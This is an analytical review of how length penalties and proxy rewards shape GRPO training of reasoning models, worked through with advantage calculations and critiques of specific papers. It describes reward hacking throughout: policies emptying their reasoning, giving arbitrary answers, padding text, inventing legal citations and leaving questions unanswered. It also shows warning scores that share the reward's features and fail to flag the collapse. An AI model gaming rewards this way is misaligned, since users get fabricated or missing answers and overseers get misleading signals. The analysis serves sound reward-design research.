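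The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and added their changes one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30 percent on AIME 2024. Leaving out truncated completions raised this to 36 percent, a looser upper clipping limit to 38, and the soft penalty to 41. Two further changes brought the score to 50. The penalty's three-point gain amounts to about one of AIME's 30 problems. The researchers averaged 32 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. They do not report how many tokens the penalty saved. They wanted stable training and welcomed longer answers, which gave the policy more room to explore.

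### Groups that differ only in length

In GRPO, even a small length penalty can determine the whole update. With the settings from the TRL example, completions of 70, 85, 90 and 100 tokens receive penalties of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table shows the advantages of these four completions when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, first with the full penalty and then with a tenth of it.

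| Tokens | All wrong, full penalty | All wrong, a tenth | Only the 100-token answer right, full penalty | Only the 100-token answer right, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +1.18 | +1.18 | +0.90 | −0.51 |
| 85 | +0.51 | +0.51 | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| 90 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −1.51 | −0.64 |
| 100 | −1.52 | −1.52 | +0.90 | +1.73 |

When all four answers are wrong, the update makes the shortest one much more probable, although it is no better than the others. Cutting the penalty to a tenth changes nothing, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If all four are right, the advantages are the same as in the first two columns, so a correct 100-token solution gets an advantage of −1.52. *APR* (2026) describes this effect for groups of right answers.

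The size of the penalty matters in a group with both right and wrong answers. At full strength, the only right answer gets the same advantage as the shortest wrong one. At a tenth of that strength, the right answer is the only one the update favors. DAPO could use the full penalty more safely because its rewards for right and wrong answers were two points apart. TRL's correctness function returns 1 or 0, so a developer who adds it to TRL's length penalty gives length twice as much weight, relative to correctness, as DAPO did.

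DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This filter has to check correctness, because one that only removed groups with identical rewards would keep four wrong answers with different length penalties. However, the researchers measured the three-point gain before they added the filter, so the penalty helped even with uniform groups included. The threshold probably limited the harm from these groups, since a group whose completions all end before 16,384 tokens gets no length penalty.

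A penalty that starts at the first token has no such safe zone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 and the reward

reward = c − 0.3 · ℓ / L,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the maximum, 8,192. They also gave a point for correct format. Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent on MATH-500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 400 steps it scored 86.8 percent with 3,279 tokens, which looks like a good trade. By step 1,200 it had fallen to 68.0 percent with 561 tokens.

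Lee and colleagues blame groups of wrong answers. The problem in these groups is that the pressure toward shorter answers does not weaken as the lengths converge. In a group of two, wrong answers of 600 and 599 tokens get the same advantages, −1 and +1, as wrong answers of 6,000 and 3,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages grow without bound as the lengths converge, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9.

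They also calculate that if the policy solves a question 20 percent of the time, only 2.8 percent of its groups of 16 answers contain no right answer. If it solves the question 5 percent of the time, the share is 44 percent. By the same calculation, if it solves the question 95 percent of the time, all 16 answers are right in 44 percent of groups. In those groups, only length and any differences in format would separate the answers.

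The penalty counted only reasoning tokens, whereas the reported lengths include the final response. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by leaving its think block empty and working out the problem afterwards. Lee and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but it would explain why, in the runs that collapsed, more than half of the groups had no spread in their rewards about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Because each reasoning token was penalized, completions with ordinary reasoning would almost never receive the same reward, but completions with empty think blocks would.

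### Penalizing only right answers

If the penalty applies only to right answers, four wrong answers all earn 0, so they no longer push the policy toward brevity. Four right answers of different lengths still get the advantages in the table.

Some right answers will still get negative advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group with 15 right answers out of 16. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so right answers of above-average length may get negative ones. This is partly what the developer wants, because the policy learns to write shorter solutions by making long ones less probable. But it does harm when a long solution contains steps that harder problems need.

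A length penalty can also make a right answer's advantage negative when wrong answers are common. In an example in *DRPO* (2025), the penalty changes a right answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17, so the update discourages that answer. The advantage of 1 without the penalty implies that half of the answers in the group were wrong.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies a related problem with the group average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 minus λ for each token, a wrong one earns 0, and n of the G answers are right, with an average length of L_c. Before the division by the standard deviation, a right answer of length ℓ has the advantage

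(1 − n/G) − λ · (ℓ − (n/G) · L_c).

The formula compares ℓ with only a fraction of the right answers' average length. If 4 of 16 answers are right and they average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is 1,000, so a right answer of 3,000 tokens counts as 2,000 tokens too long even though it is shorter than average. This lowers all the right answers' advantages equally, so it does not affect their ranking. But it reduces the advantage of being right, most noticeably on hard questions, where right answers are few and often long.

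Lee and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, which gave right answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and ignored the length of wrong ones. The model finished at 84.4 percent on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens under one random seed, but collapsed to 59.6 percent with 591 tokens under another. Restricting the penalty to right answers therefore does not always prevent collapse.

They still consider length penalties on wrong answers the main cause of collapse, because all three runs that added a small length term for wrong answers also failed. But their printed formula for those runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what their analysis assumes. They also evidently count the published method GRPO-LEAD among the rewards that penalize wrong answers by length, although their formula for it gives every wrong answer a flat −1. That run fell to 55.8 percent. The run with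 the same penalty for all answers fits their explanation better, but it is only one run.

### Bonuses for short thinking in a reward search

An automated search for reward functions produced even worse results. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions over five rounds, and after each round they showed it the earlier functions' scores. They tested each function by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 GRPO steps, with four completions per group.

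Every run also included three fixed rewards. The first gave 3 points for properly paired tags around the reasoning and the solution. The second gave 0.5 for each of the four tags that appeared exactly once and subtracted 1 for each that did not. The third gave 3 points for the right number, smaller amounts for near misses, −1.5 for other wrong numbers and −2.5 for a missing answer. The table compares these base rewards with three of the additions. The researchers ranked the rewards by F1, which combines accuracy on the answers their program could read with a measure of how often it could read one.

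| Added reward | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| 5 points for a right answer with at most 30 words of thinking, less for longer thinking | 0.059 | 3.0% |
| 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of thinking, otherwise −1 | 0.172 | 9.4% |
| 3 points for at least three lines of thinking, less for fewer lines | 0.787 | 64.9% |

With the first bonus, the policy learned to leave its reasoning almost empty and give an arbitrary number. The program could read 99.3 percent of the answers, but 1,270 of 1,319 were wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues say the bonus dominated training before the model had learned to solve any problems, so right answers were too rare to correct the policy. But the starting model, a general instruction-tuned model, could probably already solve some grade-school problems, though perhaps not in the required format.

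They also attribute this failure to a strong penalty with no check for correctness. But by their own description, only right answers earned the bonus. If so, the collapse also lowered the reward. A right answer with short thinking earned 8 points from the bonus and the answer check together, and a wrong one usually lost 1.5, so the average at 3 percent accuracy is about −1.2. A policy that kept the format, thought at length and answered 43.8 percent of questions correctly would have averaged about +0.5, even without the bonus.

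So either the code also rewarded short thinking on wrong answers, or training got stuck. The second is quite possible. Short thinking is sometimes enough on easy questions, and correct completions with short thinking would have received the largest advantages. Once the policy used short thinking on every question and was right only 3 percent of the time, about 89 percent of its groups would have contained no right answer. The policy would then have had very few examples of longer thinking helping. The collapse was probably not a fluke, because a run that combined five randomly chosen rewards, including this one, ended at 2.4 percent accuracy.

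The bonus for 100 to 400 characters did not depend on correctness. Leaving the range lowered the reward by 4 points, while a right answer earned 4.5 points more than an ordinary wrong one. Reasoning past 400 characters therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by at least 89 percentage points. Ahmadi and colleagues say that the upper limit cut harder derivations short. That may not fully explain the 9.4 percent accuracy, since 400 characters leave room for several lines of arithmetic. The policy could also earn the bonus by filling the space with useless text.

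One of the search's ten best rewards was named "solution_length_penalty", so the search does not show that every length penalty fails. Ahmadi and colleagues classify this penalty as a reward for the outcome, not for the reasoning.

### Shorter reasoning at little cost in accuracy

The small Llama model gained from writing more lines of reasoning, so it probably had little unnecessary reasoning to cut. Length penalties are more likely to work on models that already write thousands of tokens per problem. Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of their reward for correct answers, called ACOER, on the same Qwen model. The weight of the brevity bonus started at 0.02 and grew by 2 percent at a time while accuracy held. If accuracy fell by two points or more over 100 steps, the weight shrank by 5 percent. The program compared the length of each correct answer with a budget of 85 percent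 of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Brevity bonus for right answers, fixed weight (better seed) | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Brevity bonus for right answers, adaptive | 88.4% | 2,134 |
| Penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |

The adaptive reward cut tokens by 62 percent with almost no change in overall accuracy. Training on correctness alone also achieved more than 40 percent of that saving, possibly because the token limit discouraged long answers. Shorter answers reduced accuracy on the hardest problems, from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. On the easiest, accuracy stayed at 97.7 percent while the average length fell from 2,814 to 603 tokens.

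It is less clear that the adaptive weight prevented a collapse. Lee and colleagues report only one training run with it, and one of the two runs with the fixed version did not collapse either. Lowering the weight has no effect in groups of equally well-formatted right answers, so it can protect accuracy only through mixed groups. The moving budget may help more, but Lee and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

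In HAPO, Huang and colleagues applied a length reward to a problem only after the policy had solved it once. The method shortened answers by 33 to 59 percent across three models, while average accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points.

A penalty on all answers can also work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task about stories with two possible answers. The reward fell by up to 0.5 in proportion to length, and truncated answers earned nothing for correctness. The penalty improved accuracy and reduced the number of tokens. It may have been safe because a guess is right about half the time, so groups with no right answer should be rare. The researchers suspect that the penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing.

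Reflection AI used a linear length penalty to train Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company combined the penalty with an input that sets how much reasoning the model should do, and the trained model matched the earlier fine-tuned checkpoint with fewer tokens. Such an input lets one model learn several reasoning lengths, so the developer does not have to impose the same trade-off on every request. The company also says that Beam needs three to four times less inference compute than many models of its class. The length penalty does not account for all of that saving, because Beam activates only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token.

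## A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Developers of reasoning models usually combine a length penalty with a reward for right answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, instead rewarded length, citations and legal jargon, and gave no reward for right answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions, and by the end of training it left almost nine out of ten unanswered. They concluded that the model had learned not to commit itself, but the token limit may have cut its answers off.

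### Three counts in one score

The reward for a completion was

reward = 1.0 · c + 0.7 · j + 0.3 · w,

where c, j and w are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, each on a standardized scale. For a raw count x, the standardized value is (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in a sample of the starting model's answers. Values above 3 count as 3 and values below −3 count as −3, so no completion can score more than 6. The means were 0.25 citations, 0.29 legal terms and 108 words.

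Standardizing keeps the word count from dominating the other two features, but it also gives rare features a large weight. Suppose the number of citations per answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it would if citations occurred at random with an average of 0.25 per answer. The first citation then raises the reward by 2 points, and the second raises it by 1.5, which brings the citation term to its maximum. An extra word adds less than 0.005 points, so a policy would need more than 400 extra words to match the first citation.

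The questions came from LegalBench, a benchmark of 162 legal tasks. Sahoo and Shenk chose 16 tasks with yes/no answers, on subjects such as hearsay, contract clauses and judicial ethics. They trained with GRPO for four passes through 476 questions, or about 60 updates, with eight completions per question, a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and evaluated it on 20 new questions from each task, 320 in all.

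### The missing answers

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of answers in the required form | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per completion | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per completion | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per completion | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy on all questions is the share answered multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. It was 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 afterwards. If only the share answered had changed, it would have been 0.109 × 0.556 = 0.061, slightly below the actual 0.072. The missing answers therefore account for the whole fall.

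Sahoo and Shenk take the rise in accuracy from 0.556 to 0.657 as a sign that the model kept its ability to reason about law. They also warn that the second figure rests on about 35 answers, 23 of them right, and give it a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 79 percent. The two figures cover different questions. After training, 24 of the 35 answers came from three tasks: consumer contracts, sentences that may overrule an earlier decision, and causality. If we weight the starting model's accuracy on each task by the number of answers the trained model gave there, the starting model scores about 59 percent. The trained model's advantage is then two or three right answers out of 35.

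The starting model showed little legal ability either. It answered 288 questions and got 160 right, while guessing would have gotten about 144. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether training preserved or damaged legal reasoning. It used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, and Sahoo and Shenk expect the size of the effects to depend on these choices.

The accuracy fell mostly late in training. It was still 0.500 after 15 updates, then 0.440 after 30 and 0.333 after 45. Over the last 15 or so updates it fell to 0.072, a larger drop than over all the earlier updates combined.

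### A length target beyond the token limit

The length term keeps rising until a completion reaches about 308 words, three standard deviations above the starting average. The limit of 256 tokens is about 192 words, at the usual rate of three words to four tokens, so the policy could keep increasing its length reward until the program cut it off.

The answer had to come last, so a completion that ran into the limit had no answer. To give one, the policy had to stop early and give up some reward. The ceiling of 308 words implies a standard deviation of about 67 words, which gives these values for the length term:

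| Completion | Length term |
|---|---|
| "Answer: Yes" and nothing else | −0.48 |
| 108 words, the starting average | 0 |
| 178 words, ending with an answer | +0.32 |
| 193 words, cut off at the limit | +0.38 |
| 308 words, impossible within the limit | +0.90 |

Finishing about 15 words early lowers the reward by only 0.07 points, but in GRPO even that small difference can determine the update. Suppose none of the eight completions to a question contains citations or legal terms, seven run to 193 words, and one ends with an answer after 178 words. The shorter completion gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The update then makes every token of the shorter completion less probable, including the answer line and the end-of-text token.

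The other two terms also encourage long texts, because each extra sentence is a chance to use a legal term or cite a case. They probably mattered more than the length term, since the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 during training and the growth in length from 107 to 193 words accounts for only about 0.4 of that increase. A run with the length weight set to zero would show how much the other two terms lengthen the text. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that future work vary the weights, run two or three more seeds and test a model with 13 billion parameters.

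### Learned silence or a cut-off text

In the abstract of their workshop paper, Sahoo and Shenk describe the missing answers as a strategy. They call it the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer, and argue that the model learned that long texts without an answer score higher than short correct ones. Because the prompt required an answer line, they consider omitting it an active refusal to follow the instruction.

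On the other reading, the policy learned to write longer texts and never reached the answer. The average length supports this, since 193 words is almost exactly what fits into 256 tokens. The spread of lengths supports it too. Sahoo and Shenk report that the average rose by 1.84 standard deviations, using a standard deviation that combines the lengths before and after training. The rise was 86 words, so the combined standard deviation was about 47 words. The starting model's lengths alone had a standard deviation of about 67 words, so the trained model's lengths must have hardly varied, as would happen if nearly every completion stopped at the same limit.

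Even before training, the model gave an answer in the required form only 55 percent of the time on questions about personal jurisdiction, which concern whether a court has power over a particular defendant. No reward had yet led it to withhold answers, so it may already have been running out of tokens on these questions.

The printed example is inconclusive. The starting model had answered a question about a contract in two words, "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words, beginning with a clear explanation of a clause that keeps the rest of a contract in force if one provision is invalid. But the training log kept only the first 500 characters of each completion, so the excerpt doesn't show whether the text ended naturally or broke off mid-sentence.

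Sahoo and Shenk's explanation for the differences between tasks is doubtful. The trained model still answered 45 percent of questions on consumer contracts, and they suggest that the dense legal language in those prompts reduced the gain from not committing. But the reward counted only what the model wrote, not the prompt. The model also answered 45 percent of the questions about overruled decisions, so the contracts task was not the only exception. If the token limit caused the differences, the model should still answer most often on the tasks where it naturally writes least, and the average length for each task would show this.

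A developer could test the two readings without further training by giving the trained model the same 320 questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| What the trained model does with 1,024 tokens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Finishes and gives an answer | The old limit cut its answers off |
| Finishes without an answer | It learned to withhold answers |
| Keeps writing until the new limit | It learned not to stop, and the test doesn't show whether it would answer |

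In the third case, the developer could add "Answer:" to the end of each text and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Yes" or "No". Doing this for all 320 questions would also give a better estimate of the model's ability, because the result wouldn't depend on which questions the model finished. Sahoo and Shenk write that the model is usually right when forced to commit to an answer, but their figure comes from the answers it gave without being forced.

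Retraining the legal model with a limit of 512 tokens would leave room for 308 words and an answer. Most of the answers should then remain if the conflict between length and limit caused the collapse, but they should still disappear if the reward itself teaches the model not to commit.

The training logs may already contain part of the evidence. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the share of completions that were cut off and the average length of those that ended on their own. If close to 90 percent were cut off at the end of training, it is unlikely that the model was finishing its texts but leaving out the answer.

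### Whether never answering is optimal

Sahoo and Shenk also argue formally that a policy that never answers does best under this reward. They assume the model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer line. They then claim that never answering scores at least as well as any policy with the same average numbers of citations, legal terms and words, and strictly better than a policy that sometimes gives short answers.

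The first part of the claim is true but shows only a tie. Two policies with the same counts get the same reward, whether or not they answer. By the same argument, always answering is also at least as good as never answering. Without a token limit, answering has a tiny advantage below the length ceiling, because "Answer: Yes" adds two words, which are worth about 0.01 points.

The second part compares long texts with short ones. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores lower than a long essay without an answer, but also lower than the same essay with an answer at the end. The strict advantage in the proof depends on texts with answers being shorter on average, which contradicts the assumption that length doesn't depend on whether the model answers.

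The token limit makes writing legal prose and giving an answer depend on each other, because a policy that answers has to leave room for it. The best policy could write 250 tokens of legal prose and answer in the last few, losing almost no reward. A real policy can't control its length that precisely, so it has to leave a margin and loses more reward. Never answering can therefore be slightly better in practice, because of the limit rather than because the reward lacks a penalty for abstaining.

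The trained policy was also far from optimal. Its average reward was about 1.7 out of a maximum of 6, and its completions averaged fewer than one citation. An optimal policy would have put several citations and legal terms into every completion, whether or not it included an answer.

Correctness had a weight of zero in training, so the model never received feedback on whether its answers were right. This conflicts with another suggestion in the paper's discussion, that the model dropped the answer line to avoid such feedback.

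### Citations that only look plausible

Citations per completion grew about elevenfold, bringing the total across the evaluation to roughly 195. Sahoo and Shenk used a program to check the citations' form and found 89.3 percent implausible. For a citation to a law report, the program checked the report's name and required a volume number from 1 to 600, a year from 1789 to 2025 and a page number below 10,000. For a case name alone, it required only that each party's name have at least three characters.

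The program can reject real citations, because several American series of law reports run past volume 600. *Zippo v. Zippo Dot Com*, a well-known decision on personal jurisdiction and websites, is in volume 952 of *F. Supp.* The program also accepts some false names, such as "Shoe v. Washington", a garbled version of *International Shoe v. Washington* that Sahoo and Shenk found by hand. The true share of invented cases could therefore be higher or lower than 89.3 percent.

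Real readers respond to citations, even irrelevant ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. Voters favored answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209), after accounting for which models wrote the answers. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. But if voters don't check the sources, a reward model trained on their votes could learn much the same rule that Sahoo and Shenk wrote by hand.

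Not all learned judges have this preference, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed four language models and reward models and found that more citations made a response 12.8 percentage points less likely to win with the Skywork judge and 2.1 points less likely with Llama. The other two showed no significant effect. All four favored more diverse citations.

*HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to exploit, lists ways a legal answer can win an undeserved score, including made-up sources, Latin maxims without substance and more real citations than the answer needs. Another is replacing the answer with legal disclaimers, which is closer to the behavior that Sahoo and Shenk believed they had found. A learned reward would need protection from all of these, so replacing the three counts with a reward model would not by itself solve the problem.

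### Warning scores that share the reward's features

During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked the Confidence Theater Score (CTS), a warning score meant to measure how lawyerly a text looks. It uses the same three counts as the reward, with weights of 0.40 for citations, 0.35 for legal terms and 0.25 for length, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ from the reward-model loss. The average score rose from 0.836 to 0.982. After training, nearly every completion scored close to 0.99, so the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

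Citations had the largest nominal weight, but in practice the score depended mostly on length. The 203-word explanation of the contract clause contained no citations and none of the listed legal terms, yet it scored 0.988, near the top of the scale. The two-word answer scored 0.445.

The reported values also don't match the printed formula. If each count can contribute at most 3 before weighting, the highest possible CTS is σ(3), or 0.953, which is below the average after training. The starting model should have averaged about 0.5, since the counts are relative to its own output, but it averaged 0.836. The code evidently scaled at least one feature differently. The score had little room to rise even before training, though Sahoo and Shenk blame training for pushing it to its ceiling.

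As an alarm for the whole run, the CTS did rise at every checkpoint while accuracy fell. But it would also have risen if the model had learned to write longer and better answers, so it gave the developer little information beyond the rising reward. Sahoo and Shenk sensibly conclude that a monitoring measure must not share its features with the reward. They consider two of their other measures independent enough, the citation check and the regret gap. But citations were also the most heavily weighted feature of the reward. The regret gap subtracts a scaled change in correctness from the change in the reward itself, so calculating it requires knowing the right answers, and when correctness hardly changes, it mostly follows the reward curve.

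Even the correctness measure that Sahoo and Shenk logged could fail to show the collapse. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the evaluation questions, the starting model had 160 right answers and 128 wrong ones, for an average of 0.10. The trained model had 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of 0.03. The measure fell by only 0.07 while accuracy fell by 0.43, because a model that answers nothing scores almost the same as one that guesses. Sahoo and Shenk saw a flat curve near zero during training and took it as evidence that the reward had nothing to do with correctness, but the flat curve also hid the fact that the answers were disappearing.

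The KL divergence would not have revealed the problem either. After 45 updates, when the model had lost a third of its original accuracy, the divergence was still only about 0.007, because continuing in fluent prose takes only a small change at each token. The share of completions with a readable answer would have shown the problem directly, and unlike accuracy, it can be measured without an answer key.

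### The proposed repairs

Sahoo and Shenk propose three changes to the reward and estimate the weights these changes would need, but they don't train a model on any of them. The first adds their correctness measure. They argue that any positive weight makes answering preferable to not answering, and that a weight of 1 makes a short correct answer competitive with a long text that has no answer. The second subtracts at least 0.5 from completions without an answer.

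The table shows the length term plus the proposed change for texts with no citations or legal terms, first for an answer that is certainly right and then for the average answer of a model that is right 55.6 percent of the time.

| Completion | Original | Correctness, certainly right | Correctness, on average | Penalty for no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: Yes" alone | −0.48 | +0.52 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
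| 178 words with an answer | +0.32 | +1.32 | +0.43 | +0.32 |
| 193 words, no answer | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −0.12 |

A short answer known to be right would score higher than the unfinished text, but the policy can't identify which of its answers are right. Since wrong answers lose a point, answering is worth only 0.556 − 0.444, or about 0.11 points, on average. That is enough to make up for stopping 15 words early if the correctness term has a weight of 1, but not if the weight is below about 0.6. On four of the 16 tasks, the starting model's answers were wrong more often than right, so the correctness term would reward not answering until the model learned to answer better.

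The penalty for missing answers is more reliable in this setting because it doesn't depend on accuracy. It works like the format rewards for boxed answers and has the same weakness, since a policy could end every text with "Answer: Yes" regardless of the question. It also wouldn't make answers short. With a penalty of 0.5, a long text with an answer still scores 0.8 points higher than a two-word answer.

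The third repair counts only citations that pass the plausibility check. This would remove the reward for impossible volume numbers, but a policy could still be rewarded for citing any two invented names of three letters each. Sahoo and Shenk recommend also looking up the most frequent citations in a legal database, which would catch invented names that the policy repeats but not names it makes up anew each time. Neither check would bring back the missing answers.

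A developer could also directly remove the conflict between the length term and the token limit. If the length term stopped rising at one standard deviation above the average instead of three, it would reach its maximum at about 175 words, or 233 tokens, leaving 23 tokens for the answer. A longer text would still have more room for citations and legal terms, however. Asking for the answer in the first line would prevent the limit from cutting it off, but the model would then have to answer before writing out any reasoning.
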